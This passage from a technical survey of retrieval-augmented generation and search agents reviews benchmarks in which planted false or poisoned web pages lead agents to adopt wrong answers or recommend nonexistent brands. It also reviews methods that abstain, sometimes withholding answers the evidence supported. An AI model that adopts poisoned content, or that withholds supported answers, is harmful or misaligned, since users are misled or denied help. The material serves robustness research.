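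Hossain and colleagues compared EvidentialRAG with ordinary RAG and two methods that check retrieved passages. In Self-RAG, the model assesses the passages and its own draft. Corrective RAG grades the retrieval and takes corrective steps if it seems poor. All four methods used the same documents and generator.

The main test used the ambiguous part of CRAG, in which the retrieved evidence is unreliable or contradictory. CRAG is a benchmark of factual questions with web pages. The table gives percentages of responses. A false claim is one that the evidence contradicts or doesn't support. A response acknowledges the conflict if it presents the competing claims without committing to one.

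| Method | With a false claim | Acknowledges the conflict | Abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 68.4 | 12.1 | 5.2 |
| Self-RAG | 52.1 | 28.4 | 18.4 |
| Corrective RAG | 45.3 | 35.2 | 25.1 |
| EvidentialRAG | 34.8 | 51.2 | 39.2 |

False claims appeared in 34.8% of EvidentialRAG's responses, compared with 45.3% of Corrective RAG's, but EvidentialRAG also abstained more often (39.2% vs. 25.1%). If abstentions contain no false claims, 57% of EvidentialRAG's actual answers contained one, compared with 60% of Corrective RAG's. By this estimate, about 8 points of the 10.5-point reduction come from answering fewer questions. Hossain and colleagues argue that the improvement isn't just due to refusals, because "factuality F1" rose from 38.5 to 47.1, but they don't define this score.

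Abstaining can still be the right choice when the evidence is poor. Hossain and colleagues report that 72.5% of EvidentialRAG's refusals and noncommittal answers were justified, compared with 55.3% for Corrective RAG. In the other 27.5%, EvidentialRAG withheld an answer that the evidence supported.

On ordinary questions, EvidentialRAG was nearly as accurate as Corrective RAG. Its exact match was 53.8% on the standard part of CRAG, compared with 54.1% for Corrective RAG. On MuSiQue, whose questions require facts from several documents, EvidentialRAG scored 53.8% and Corrective RAG scored 54.5%. EvidentialRAG abstained on 5.2% of MuSiQue questions, compared with 12.5% for Corrective RAG.

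ConflictQA tests questions whose documents contradict the model's memory. On its standard questions, EvidentialRAG scored slightly higher than Corrective RAG, with an exact match of 49.2% against 48.6%. On 1,000 questions with such a contradiction, EvidentialRAG made false claims in 38.5% of responses, compared with 49.2% for Corrective RAG, and acknowledged the conflict in 54.2%, compared with 31.5%. It is unclear how it did so, because the fusion rule has no term for the model's memory. If all the passages agree with one another, K is 0 even when they contradict that memory.

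The comparison of fusion rules supports keeping conflict as uncertainty. On ambiguous CRAG questions, 45.6% of responses contained a false claim with Dempster's normalised rule, compared with 34.8% with λ = 0.6 and 35.2% with λ = 1. The results for the two λ values are too close to show which is better.

The comparison with other methods omits a simple baseline, an ordinary prompt that tells the model to report disagreements. EvidentialRAG's generator receives such an instruction whenever U falls in the middle range, and responses that follow it score higher on the measure of conflict. On CONFLICTS, describing the type of conflict in the prompt was enough to change how models answered disputed questions.

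Errors in the first step may also add up across passages. On 100 annotated passages, the small model extracted the right claim 91.4% of the time. If errors were independent, it would extract the right claim from all five passages for about 64% of questions. The method is faster than Corrective RAG, though, with Hossain and colleagues reporting 2.1 seconds per question, compared with 3.5 for Corrective RAG and 1.2 for ordinary RAG.

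All the EvidentialRAG results come from a single unreplicated preprint, and some of its figures are odd. When Hossain and colleagues raised the two thresholds from 0.20 and 0.50 to 0.50 and 0.80, abstentions fell from 48.5% to 28.4% and false claims fell from 38.2% to 32.1%, although the paper describes a trade-off between the two. The paper also reports 14.1 GB of graphics memory for a system whose 70-billion-parameter generator alone would need about 35 GB, even at four bits per parameter. The prompts and evaluation scripts are available only on request.

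### Weighing documents during decoding

EvidentialRAG settles how to respond before the generator writes anything. Li, Khondaker and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, intervene while it writes. A language model produces text one token at a time, and at each step it gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. Their method, DCCD, adjusts these scores in favour of the document that seems most useful, without any training:

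1. For each document d_i, the model answers whether the document contains enough information for the question. The document confidence is the probability of "yes" as a share of "yes" and "no" together:

   q_i = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

2. At each step, the model computes logits z_full from all documents together and logits z_i from each document alone.
3. The method measures how clearly each document points to one next token. It takes the m most likely tokens and, like EvidentialRAG, treats their scores as Dirichlet evidence, with α_v = log(1 + exp(z_i[v])) + 1 for token v. With S as the sum of these values and ψ as the digamma function, the token confidence is

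   c_i = 1 − (1 / log m) · Σ (α_v / S) · [ψ(S + 1) − ψ(α_v + 1)]

   The sum is the expected entropy, a measure of how widely the probability is spread over the tokens.
4. Each document's total score is s_i = q_i + c_i. The method picks the document with the highest score (+) and the one with the lowest (−), and computes

   z = z_full + (s_+ − s_−) · (z_+ − z_−)

Suppose the model gives "Lind" a logit of 2.3 and "Amado" 2.0 when it sees the full context. With only the museum's website, which has the highest total score, it gives "Amado" 5 and "Lind" 1. With only the café page, which has the lowest, it gives both names 1. If the two total scores differ by 0.8, "Amado" rises to 2.0 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.2 while "Lind" stays at 2.3, so the answer changes to Amado.

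However, the document confidence measures whether a page contains an answer, not whether the answer is true. The outdated travel guide also answers the question, and if it scored highest, the same adjustment would favour Lind.

To test this case, Li and colleagues built DRQA, a benchmark of 568 questions about invented company facts, such as the percentage by which a supermarket reduced food waste in one quarter of 2024. Each question comes with five documents (emails, chats and reports). One is correct, one gives a false answer in slightly hesitant language, one is older and gives an earlier value, and two are noise. A larger version gives each question ten documents, of which one is correct, two are false, two are outdated and five are noise.

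Every model scored 0% on DRQA without documents, so memory cannot help settle these conflicts, which makes DRQA a cleaner test than FaithEval. The table shows accuracy as judged by an LLM.

| Model | Ordinary decoding, 5 documents | DCCD, 5 documents | Ordinary decoding, 10 documents | DCCD, 10 documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 11.4 | 16.7 | 7.4 | 12.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 17.8 | 21.5 | 10.6 | 13.0 |
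| Phi-3-medium (14B) | 15.0 | 20.3 | 10.9 | 12.3 |

DCCD improved every score, but all of them are still low. With five documents, three contain an answer, so picking one of the three at random and copying it correctly would succeed 33% of the time. With ten documents, this would succeed 20% of the time. The judge may have been strict, since the reference is the whole original fact, which can include details the question doesn't ask for.

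Each document shows its date, and the outdated value refers to a different period from the correct one. If the question names the second quarter of 2024, a careful reader could reject a figure for early 2023. Larger models than these might use such clues better.

On four standard datasets, including Natural Questions, DCCD's gains over ordinary decoding were below 2 points. Tests with Qwen3.5-2B on DRQA show that DCCD's gain there comes mostly from document confidence. Choosing documents by that score alone changed accuracy by less than 0.3 points. Using token confidence alone reduced accuracy from 16.7% to 10.4% with five documents, which is worse than ordinary decoding. These results also come from a single unreplicated preprint.

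With five documents, DCCD has to run the model six times for every token, once with all the documents together and once with each one alone. It also requires access to the model's logits, whereas EvidentialRAG requires only text from its models. DCCD cannot abstain, and at least 78% of its answers on DRQA were wrong.

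## Search agents among misleading pages: DRNoise

The systems described so far retrieve documents once and then answer. A search agent is a language model that writes its own queries, reads the results, and decides after each search whether to search again or answer. Products such as Gemini Deep Research work this way and write a report at the end. A change in how the agent words its queries can affect the results at each step.

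Suppose an agent's first search about the Aldmere Museum returns only the old travel guide. The agent could look for recent news, find the press release about Ruth Amado and correct itself. Or it could treat Peter Lind as the answer, search for interviews with him and collect more old pages. *FALCA* (2026) describes this tendency to accept a weakly supported answer early and carry it into later steps. It proposes training in which a "falsifier" challenges each candidate answer first.

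### Answers that no single page states

*DRNoise* (2026) presents a benchmark of 100 questions that test whether agents check a doubtful claim. In one, the agent must work out which supplier's safety certification was still valid at the end of March 2024 and which also had no late arrivals among its three deliveries that month. The answer is Brindle Components, but no document states this. The agent has to match vendor codes to names, look up when certifications expire, compare scheduled and actual arrival times, and rule out the other suppliers. A second set of records, from accounts payable and the delivery gate, leads to the same answer.

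Each question has two versions of the searchable collection:

clean = B ∪ E_A ∪ E_B

noisy = B ∪ E_A ∪ E_B ∪ {F}

B is a large set of background documents, E_A and E_B are the two sets of records, and F is one page that directly states a false answer. In the supplier example, F is a trade review that names Orison Fabrication. The records show that this answer is wrong, and they are available in both versions, so any difference in the answers comes from the added page, apart from random variation between runs.

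The researchers gave five models the same search tool. Each search returned five extracts of up to 512 tokens, and the agent could make up to 100 searches. The table shows averages over three runs. The last column, which the paper calls conditional deference, shows how often a model switched to the false answer on questions it had answered correctly in the clean version.

| Model | Correct, clean | Correct, noisy | Switched to the false answer |
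|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 98.1% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 80.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.0% | 5.7% | 61.3% |

Qwen3-32B lost the fewest points only because it answered few questions correctly in the clean version. GPT-5.4 and MiMo v2.5 were about equally accurate in the clean version but differed in the noisy one, so accuracy with good documents doesn't predict resistance to a false page.

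The benchmark has ten questions of each of ten types. The false page always gives an answer in the form the question requires, such as a date or a ranking. The next table shows the number of correct answers in one run.

| What the agent has to find | GPT-5.4, clean | GPT-5.4, noisy | Gemini 3.5 Flash, clean | Gemini 3.5 Flash, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A supplier or other entity, by comparing records | 10 | 1 | 8 | 5 |
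| The latest qualifying date | 6 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| Whether all stated conditions hold (yes or no) | 10 | 4 | 10 | 4 |
| The top three, in order | 10 | 5 | 10 | 7 |
| A person, by linking several tables | 10 | 0 | 9 | 3 |
| The branch that meets every criterion | 10 | 0 | 10 | 7 |
| A code name | 8 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| All items that qualify | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| The source of a discrepancy | 7 | 2 | 10 | 2 |
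| A total cost | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 |

On yes/no questions, any wrong answer matches the false page, which could make the number of switches look too high. But in this run, GPT-5.4 also switched on at least 62 of the 71 other questions it had answered correctly.

### Stopping too early

For all 100 questions in the noisy version, GPT-5.4's search results included the false page and at least one true record. The agent averaged 7.1 searches per question in the clean version and 4.5 in the noisy one. It retrieved a complete set of records for 45 questions in the clean version but only 16 in the noisy one. A complete set wasn't always necessary, since GPT-5.4 answered 81 of the clean questions correctly, perhaps by combining records from both sets.

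The paper separates finding a refutation from using it. If r is the probability that the agent finds evidence against the false answer before it stops, the probability that it gives the false answer is

d = (1 − r) · δ₀ + r · δ₁

where δ₀ is the probability of a false answer without the refutation and δ₁ the probability with it. Suppose that finding the refutation takes m more searches, and that before each one the agent stops with probability s. Then r = (1 − s)^m. With s = 0.2 and m = 3, r is 0.51. An agent that uses every refutation perfectly but otherwise believes the false page would still be wrong 49% of the time. A higher limit on searches would not help, because the agent stops by choice. GPT-5.4 used fewer than five of its 100 searches on average.

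To remove the need for searching, the researchers gave GPT-5.4 all the original records for each question at once. It answered all 100 questions correctly without the false page and 91 with it. Those 91 include at least 59 of the 68 questions on which the agent had switched to the false answer. The model could usually resolve the contradiction once it had all the evidence, although it also no longer had to pick the relevant records out of a large collection.

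### A failure after finding the evidence

Early stopping does not explain every error. The researchers examined three failed GPT-5.4 runs. In one, the question was which supplier had a current certification on 30 April and had made three on-time deliveries that month. The correct answer was Palisade Coatings, but the false page named Rook Machining.

By the seventh search, the agent had retrieved records of Palisade's certification and its three punctual deliveries, as well as a record of a Rook shipment due at 11:30 that arrived at 12:06. The ninth search returned the late arrival again, but the agent still answered Rook Machining. In the clean version, it answered Palisade after only five searches.

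The agent had therefore found the contrary evidence twice. The search history doesn't show whether the model overlooked the arrival time or considered the review more reliable. In another of the three runs, the agent stopped after two searches, before finding anything that contradicted the false page.

The researchers picked these runs to illustrate different failures, so the selection doesn't show how common each kind is. In 10 of the 68 runs where the agent switched to the false answer, it had retrieved a complete set of records. It probably had enough evidence to reject the false answer in more than 10 runs, because one late delivery rules out a supplier.

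### What reduced the effect

The researchers changed one condition at a time for GPT-5.4.

| Condition | Correct, noisy | Switched to the false answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original test | 12 of 100 | 84.0% |
| General instruction to verify the answer | 28 of 100 | 69.1% |
| Instruction to check summaries against records | 67 of 100 | 19.8% |
| Instruction to cite at least two records | 64 of 100 | 21.0% |
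| False answer in a tentative forum post | 35 of 100 | 54.3% |
| False answer in an official audit report | 12 of 100 | 82.7% |
| Another page states the true answer directly | 63 of 100 | 35.8% |

The two specific instructions worked best, but they warn the agent about the exact problem in the test. An operator rarely knows in advance which kind of page will be wrong, so the result for the general instruction is a better guide to what a prompt can achieve.

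The last row is the most relevant to ordinary web searches, where some page often states the right answer. In DRNoise, normally only the false answer is stated outright on a page, so the main results reflect a severe test. Even when one page stated the right answer and another stated the false one, GPT-5.4 changed its answer on more than a third of the questions it had answered correctly.

The effect also appeared with a different retriever and a different agent. With BM25, GPT-5.4 answered only 23 clean questions correctly, and switched to the false answer on all of them. In MiroFlow, an agent framework that divides work between a main agent and a sub-agent, GPT-5.4 fell from 70% to 22%. This result comes from a single run with different search limits, so it doesn't show which framework is more robust.

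### Whether later searches correct an error

*Is Deep Research Reliable?* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that write long reports, using 100 research tasks and two open-source frameworks, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each with three models. Without misleading documents, no report reached the chosen false conclusion. With one such document available, 54.7% of reports reached it, and with five, 58.3% did.

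The timing of the misleading pages mattered more than their number. Reports adopted the false conclusion in 40.5% of cases when the misleading material arrived before the research began, 44.2% when it arrived during the research, and 85.5% when it arrived just before the final writing. Later research seems to remove some early errors, though many survive to the final report. Some may disappear without being checked, because WebThinker compresses what it reads and could lose a false claim along with other details.

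Before these tests, Zhu and colleagues had five models with web search check each document separately, and kept only the documents that all five judged misleading. Three of those models also powered the agents that adopted the false conclusions. Because of this selection, the study can't measure how well models detect misinformation in general, but it shows that a model can recognise a false page when asked and still rely on it during a longer task.

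Adding an instruction to verify evidence reduced adoption in DeerFlow from 60–76% to 37–57%, depending on the model. Having another agent check the finished report claim by claim reduced it to 20–58%. Using both gave 15–62%, and for one model the combination did worse than either alone. The checking agent searched the same collection, so it could find the misleading documents again.

An agent's own earlier mistake can also mislead it. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) took wrong answers that models had given from memory and placed each one in the conversation, as an earlier guess, before the search. The share of final answers that repeated the guess rose from 2% to 10% for Qwen3.5-35B and from 3% to 21% for Nemotron-3-Nano.

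When each search returned 20 results instead of five, the share of answer-bearing documents found rose by 8.6 points, but accuracy rose by only 0.5 points (95% confidence interval −5.0 to 6.0). Here the agents saw previews and had to open pages to read them in full. Even when Pagadala and colleagues put a page with the answer at the top of the first results, the agents opened a decisive source in only 36% to 46% of runs.

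When the researchers put the decisive passage into the context, Qwen3.5 answered correctly in 44 of 50 runs and Nemotron in 21 of 52. In another 19 runs, Nemotron kept searching until it reached the limit and gave no answer. These tests covered only 25 or 26 questions per model, but they show that more searching can also prevent an agent from using evidence it already has.

True pages can also mislead. In *Lazy Grounding*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) added accurate documents that answered a slightly different question from the one asked. Accuracy fell by 5.9 points on average and by up to 17.3.

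### DeepStress: when all the results get worse

DRNoise adds one false page to an otherwise reliable collection, whereas *DeepStress* (Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet, 2026) controls every search result. It replaces the search engine with a language model that writes one document per query, and varies whether the source looks trustworthy, the text is relevant and the claims are true. It changes one property at a time, so that all, half or none of the documents have it. The study tested 12 systems on 400 questions, half from HotpotQA and half from BrowseComp-Plus, with up to 100 tool calls per question.

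The rate of wrong answers from Search-R1, a 7-billion-parameter agent, rose from 19.5% to 79.2% when no documents were relevant. GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini more often abstained or ran out of searches. False documents were harder to reject than irrelevant ones. DR-Tulu, another open agent, answered wrongly 59.1% of the time when every document was false and 33.8% when every document was irrelevant.

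Systems did better with false documents when they could recall the answer. Given only false documents, GPT-5-mini at medium reasoning effort still answered 60% of the HotpotQA questions correctly, but systems scored almost zero on BrowseComp-Plus, whose answers they mostly could not recall. DRNoise resembles BrowseComp-Plus in this respect because its answers depend on invented records.

The false page shortened searches in DRNoise, but in DeepStress the average amount of computation nearly doubled as documents went from fully reliable to fully degraded. A likely explanation is that agents are more willing to stop after finding a complete answer than after finding irrelevant or suspicious results.

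More reasoning helped only up to a point. The table shows GPT-5-mini's results. The degraded column averages the three settings in which one property was absent from every document. Cost combines generated tokens, a quarter of the input tokens and 500 units per search.

| Reasoning effort | Correct, reliable documents | Correct, degraded documents | Cost, reliable documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 71% | 41% | 1,700 |
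| Medium | 81% | 43% | 8,900 |
| High | 63% | 27% | 34,300 |

At high effort, the model used up its searches on 32.0% of questions even with reliable documents, and on 62.7% when the sources looked untrustworthy.

Rousseau and colleagues also propose a score that gives credit for caution. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong or malformed one earns 0, and an abstention or exhausted search earns 1 − ρ, where ρ is the product of the shares of trustworthy, relevant and true documents. GPT-5-mini at high effort scored highest with degraded documents, at 0.96, although it answered only 27% of questions correctly. When only the appearance of trustworthiness was missing, every document was still true, so a model could earn full credit for withholding an answer that the evidence supported.

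### Stronger models and longer searches

*Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 120 requests for product recommendations. The agents searched a collection of 72,039 real web pages, plus added pages about brands that do not exist. The support for these brands ranged from bare claims to apparent corroboration. The table gives the share of runs that ended with the agent recommending a nonexistent brand, counting only runs in which it encountered that brand.

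| Model | Bare claims | Apparent corroboration | Bare claims, cautionary prompt | Apparent corroboration, cautionary prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 29.7% | 51.6% | 17.2% | 33.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | 46.8% | 33.3% | 42.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 37.5% | 35.9% | 10.9% | 18.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 35.9% | 43.8% | 18.8% | 37.5% |

Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-27B recommended fewer false brands when they could search and open pages over several rounds than when they received the top pages from one search, but they became only slightly better at identifying what was wrong with the evidence. Reasoning also reduced false recommendations, from 47.8% to 38.1% for Kimi K3 and from 50.3% to 34.2% for Qwen3.8-27B. Unlike in DeepStress, the agents had to answer after at most ten rounds, which may have prevented the endless searches that hurt GPT-5-mini.

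Across the ten models, the cautionary prompt raised the share of runs that found independent evidence about the brand from about 2% to 17%. With that prompt, only 23 runs first accepted a false brand and then found independent evidence, and 17 of those dropped the brand. These figures suggest that such checks are rare but usually lead to a correction, whereas Bi and colleagues conclude that they seldom do.

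A model that resists one kind of misleading page may not resist another. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on recommendations in health, finance, law and consumer technology. The share of misled answers ranged from 0.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the second-highest rate, 25.8%, although it kept the most correct answers on DRNoise. DeepSeek V4 Flash, which kept almost none on DRNoise, had a slightly lower rate of 20.1%.

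Misleading pages fooled the models more often when different sources agreed, but not when one source was repeated. In experiments by Schuster and colleagues, however, repeated text alone swayed models, so the effect of repetition may depend on the task.

Larger models did better within some families. DeepSeek V4 Pro was misled in 9.1% of Chen and colleagues' cases, less than half the rate of DeepSeek V4 Flash. But Zhu and colleagues found a different pattern in long reports. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the highest general capability rating of their three models, but it adopted the false conclusion in 60% of WebThinker's reports, more often than either of the others.

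## The same question in other words: tests of query sensitivity

A search agent writes many of its own queries, but it starts from a question that a user has worded. An ordinary RAG system depends on that wording even more, because it usually searches with the question as it stands. Perçin and colleagues measured how much small changes to a question affect each part of such a system. They start from questions like "when does the cannes film festival take place" and change them in five ways:

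- Redundancy adds facts that don't help to answer the question, for example that the festival celebrates cinema and attracts actors from all over the world.
- Formal tone turns the question into "When is the Cannes Film Festival set to be held?"
- Ambiguity turns it into "When might the Cannes Film Festival be held?"
- Typing errors in 10% of words produce "take plac".
- Typing errors in 25% of words produce "takr place". The question is short, so this example has only one error too, but longer questions get several.

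GPT-4o wrote the first three kinds, and a program inserted the typing errors.

The formal versions come closest to true paraphrases. The ambiguous versions do not test paraphrase, because GPT-4o was instructed to make the question unclear, for instance by replacing "rapper" with "artist".

### Testing each part separately

The study covers 1,496 questions from Natural Questions, 1,494 from HotpotQA and 378 from BioASQ. HotpotQA questions require facts from several articles, and BioASQ is a biomedical dataset. Each question has five variants of every kind. Perçin and colleagues combined four retrievers with three generators of 7 to 8 billion parameters (Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5) into 12 pipelines. Two of the retrievers, BGE and Contriever, are dense. The other two are versions of BM25, one that searches only a document's text and one that also searches its title.

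To find where errors arise, the researchers tested the retriever alone, the generator without documents, the generator with only the correct documents, and the whole pipeline with the five documents the retriever returned.

The table gives Recall@5 in percent for BGE and for the text-only version of BM25.

| Dataset and retriever | Original | Redundancy | Formal tone | Ambiguity | Typing errors, 10% | Typing errors, 25% |
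|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, BGE | 71.8 | 66.9 | 69.3 | 64.5 | 62.9 | 47.8 |
| HotpotQA, BM25 | 60.8 | 44.7 | 54.2 | 49.4 | 54.3 | 41.9 |
| Natural Questions, BGE | 64.6 | 55.1 | 61.7 | 51.6 | 50.0 | 34.4 |
| Natural Questions, BM25 | 35.9 | 23.6 | 32.8 | 23.6 | 25.9 | 17.1 |
| BioASQ, BGE | 36.1 | 33.0 | 34.8 | 30.2 | 30.4 | 27.8 |
| BioASQ, BM25 | 45.2 | 25.0 | 37.9 | 33.4 | 35.9 | 29.9 |

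Rewriting questions in a formal tone did the least damage. It lowered BGE's scores by 1 to 3 points and BM25's by 3 to 7, so a clean paraphrase was a fairly minor problem for retrieval. Typing errors in 25% of words did the most damage in 10 of the 12 combinations of retriever and dataset.

Added words hurt dense retrievers much less than they hurt BM25. On BioASQ, redundancy lowered BGE's score by 3 points and BM25's by 20. If a question mentions cinema and actors, BM25 ranks pages with those words higher, whereas the main subject can still dominate the vector that a dense retriever compares.

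Perçin and colleagues also conclude that sparse retrievers are more robust to typing errors, but their numbers only partly support this. With errors in 25% of words, BGE lost 30 points on Natural Questions and BM25 lost 19. But BM25 started from a much lower score and lost 52% of it, while BGE lost 47%. On HotpotQA, BM25 lost slightly less than BGE in both points and percentage, and on BioASQ it lost more in both.

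### When the generator has the right documents

Typing errors greatly reduced the generators' accuracy when they had to answer from memory. Accuracy mostly recovered when they were given the correct documents, especially when only 10% of words had errors, probably because the documents spell the names correctly. If someone asks who runs the "Aldmare Museum", a page about the Aldmere Museum makes the intended question obvious.

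Correct documents didn't prevent the loss of accuracy from every kind of change to the question. Ambiguity lowered accuracy with and without them. Redundancy had little effect on the two general datasets but caused large drops on BioASQ in both settings. A model's performance from memory also didn't predict how well it would use documents. Mistral was the best of the three models with correct documents, although its results from memory varied between datasets.

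In a full pipeline, the retriever has to find the documents using the misspelled question. Perçin and colleagues therefore checked which part's losses went together with losses in the final answer. For each part, they calculated the Pearson correlation

r = corr(part(q') − part(q), pipeline(q') − pipeline(q))

where q is the original question, q' is the changed one, and each term is a score. For the retriever the score is Recall@5, and for the generator and the pipeline it is Match, the looser alternative to exact match. The table shows the results for BGE with Llama 3.1.

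| Dataset and part | Redundancy | Formal tone | Ambiguity | Typing errors, 10% | Typing errors, 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, retriever | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Natural Questions, generator with correct documents | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| BioASQ, retriever | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| BioASQ, generator with correct documents | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.04 | 0.12 |

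On Natural Questions, the retriever had the stronger correlation for every kind of change. On BioASQ, this was true only for typing errors, while the effects of redundancy, formal tone and ambiguity were more closely linked to the generator. When BM25 replaced BGE on BioASQ, the retriever had the stronger correlation for redundancy too (0.27 against 0.18), as BM25's 20-point loss would suggest. An operator would therefore have to run these tests on their own system to know which part to fix.

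These correlations are weak. Even the highest, 0.40, accounts for only 16% of the variation in the pipeline's losses. This may be partly because an answer either matches or doesn't, which limits how strong the correlations can be. Perçin and colleagues also report averages over the five variants, which don't show how often the answers to the same question differ.

### Informal, polite and translated questions

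People often type less formally than the authors of benchmark questions. Cao, Bhandari and colleagues (2025), in *Out of Style*, tested this and other differences in style on four datasets: Natural Questions, MS MARCO, which contains queries to the Bing search engine, and PopQA and EntityQuestions, which ask simple questions about people, places and things. They used 5,000 questions from each dataset for every kind of rewrite:

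- A less formal question might begin with "Hey" and end with "I'm kinda curious!"
- A less readable one refers to a new film as an "upcoming cinematic production".
- A more polite one begins "Would you be so kind as to share".
- Typing errors add, delete or replace letters, as in "ecome extinct".
- Round-trip translation takes the question into Afrikaans and back, which can change its grammar.

GPT-4o-mini wrote three versions of each question for the first three kinds. Nine generators with 2 to 72 billion parameters then answered from the top five passages. The next table shows how much performance fell relative to the original questions, averaged over the four datasets. Retrieval appears to count as successful if the top five passages include the answer, and a generated answer counts as correct if it contains an accepted answer.

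| Rewrite | Retrieval with Contriever | Retrieval with ModernBERT | Answers with ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round-trip translation | −19.1% | −20.1% | −27.6% |
| Typing errors | −22.2% | −14.8% | −12.6% |
| Less formal | −21.7% | −11.7% | −12.3% |
| Less readable | −13.9% | −13.9% | −16.2% |
| More polite | −6.9% | −6.1% | −6.8% |

These are relative losses, which look larger than losses in percentage points. The biggest drop in retrieval was 40%, when Contriever's success rate on MS MARCO fell from 25% to 15% for informal questions.

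Informal rewrites did more harm in this study than formal rewrites did in the tests by Perçin and colleagues. The informal rewrites were also about 14 tokens longer than the originals on average, so they changed both tone and length. But length alone doesn't explain the losses, because the polite rewrites were about 7 tokens longer and did little harm, while the translated questions were slightly shorter than the originals.

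The effect of translation is hard to interpret because translation sometimes changed names. In one example, the ship HMS Blankney became "HMS Blankey". Two annotators checked 250 rewrites for Cao and colleagues and judged that about 95% kept their meaning, but the rules allowed up to two changed characters in a name. A retriever can easily miss a ship whose name has lost a letter. Some of the losses that the paper attributes to sentence structure may come from misspelled names. These would hurt most on datasets about specific entities, such as PopQA, which did have the largest losses from translation.

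The measured loss also depends on how answers are scored. On Natural Questions, polite wording reduced the share of answers containing the accepted one by about 5% but exact matches by 45%, because the models mostly gave the same information in longer sentences. Scoring with an LLM judge also showed smaller losses in some cases. For Qwen2.5-72B on MS MARCO, informal wording lowered the original score by 21% but the judge's score by only 4%. On PopQA, the two methods gave similar results.

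On PopQA, rewording the questions reduced accuracy by 22.5% on average with retrieval and by 10.8% without it. This is compatible with the finding that correct documents offset the effect of typing errors, because Perçin and colleagues supplied those documents however the question was written, whereas here a retriever had to find them using the altered wording.

The right passages were often still retrieved, but ranked lower. For questions with typing errors, Contriever's relative loss was 22% when it returned five passages but 12% when it returned 100. A reranker can move such passages back up. On PopQA, adding a reranker improved retrieval by 16.6% for rewritten questions and 7.4% for the originals. It also improved Qwen2.5-7B's answers by 8.5% and 1.8%, respectively. Results were still worse for the rewritten questions than for the originals.

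Cao and colleagues also tested HyDE, a method in which a language model writes a hypothetical passage answering the question, and the retriever searches with that passage. HyDE made retrieval 11% worse for translated questions and 5.4% worse for the original questions, but improved it by 2.6% on average for the other four kinds of rewrite. If a question contains a wrong name, the hypothetical passage will probably repeat it.

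### Correcting typing errors before answering

Correcting the question would be the most direct remedy, but Perçin and colleagues point out that a spell checker takes extra computation and may reject specialist or new words, such as "agentic". *QE-RAG* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark to test other solutions. It adds three kinds of error to six question-answering datasets: common misspellings, slips to a neighbouring key, and confusions between letters that look alike, as in handwriting recognition. One version has errors in 20% of the questions and another in 40%.

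They first tried all four combinations of the question and its documents, using only the questions with errors:

| Question given to the generator | Documents retrieved with | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| With errors | Question with errors | Measures the uncorrected system |
| With errors | Correct question | Measures the benefit of better retrieval |
| Correct | Question with errors | Measures the benefit of a clear question for the generator |
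| Correct | Correct question | Measures the benefit of both |

Correcting either side improved the answers, and correcting both gave the best results, so the errors affected the answers through both the retriever and the generator. This test uses the documents a real retriever returns, unlike the test with only correct documents.

Zhang and colleagues then built a remedy for each side. For the retriever, they trained BGE on HotpotQA questions, 20% of which had errors, with the loss

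L = −log [exp(sim(q', d₊)/τ) / (exp(sim(q', d₊)/τ) + Σ exp(sim(q', d₋)/τ))]

Here q' is the question with errors, d₊ is a document relevant to the correct question, the sum runs over unrelated documents d₋, sim is the cosine similarity of the vectors, and τ controls how sharply the loss separates them. Training moves the misspelled question's vector towards that of the relevant document and away from those of the unrelated ones.

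The second remedy adds correction:

1. The retrained retriever searches with the misspelled question.
2. A language model, fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, reads the question and the retrieved documents and writes a corrected question.
3. The system uses the corrected question to search again and answer.

The documents help because they may contain the right spelling of a name that the model can't produce on its own. This method needs one more search and one more model call than ordinary RAG.

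The table gives average F1 over the six datasets and two generators, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B.

| Method | No errors | Errors in 20% of questions | Errors in 40% of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 41.8 | 38.0 | 34.4 |
| Retrained retriever and query correction | 42.3 | 40.2 | 37.5 |

Averaging over all questions makes the effect look small. If errors in 20% of the questions lower the overall score by 3.8 points, each affected question loses about 19 points, or nearly half its expected score. The figures for 40% give almost the same estimate.

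Using both remedies reduced the loss caused by the errors by 43% when 20% of the questions had errors and by 35% when 40% did. The method did not worsen results on correct questions, whereas asking the model to correct each question before searching lowered F1 on them from 41.8 to 27.9. Zhang and colleagues attribute this drop to overcorrection, in which a model replaces unusual but correct words with more common ones.

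They also conclude that more advanced RAG methods are not robust to typing errors, but some of these methods did badly even on questions without errors. HyDE scored only 12.8 on those questions, so its low score on questions with errors is little evidence about its robustness.

### Systems that decide when to search

An adaptive RAG system searches only when it seems necessary, so rewording a question can also change whether the system searches and how much computation the answer takes. In *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations*, Jang, Sundriyal and colleagues (2026) tested two such methods. DRAGIN searches when the probabilities and attention weights of the generated tokens suggest that the model is uncertain. Search-o1 searches when the model itself writes a query for information it needs.

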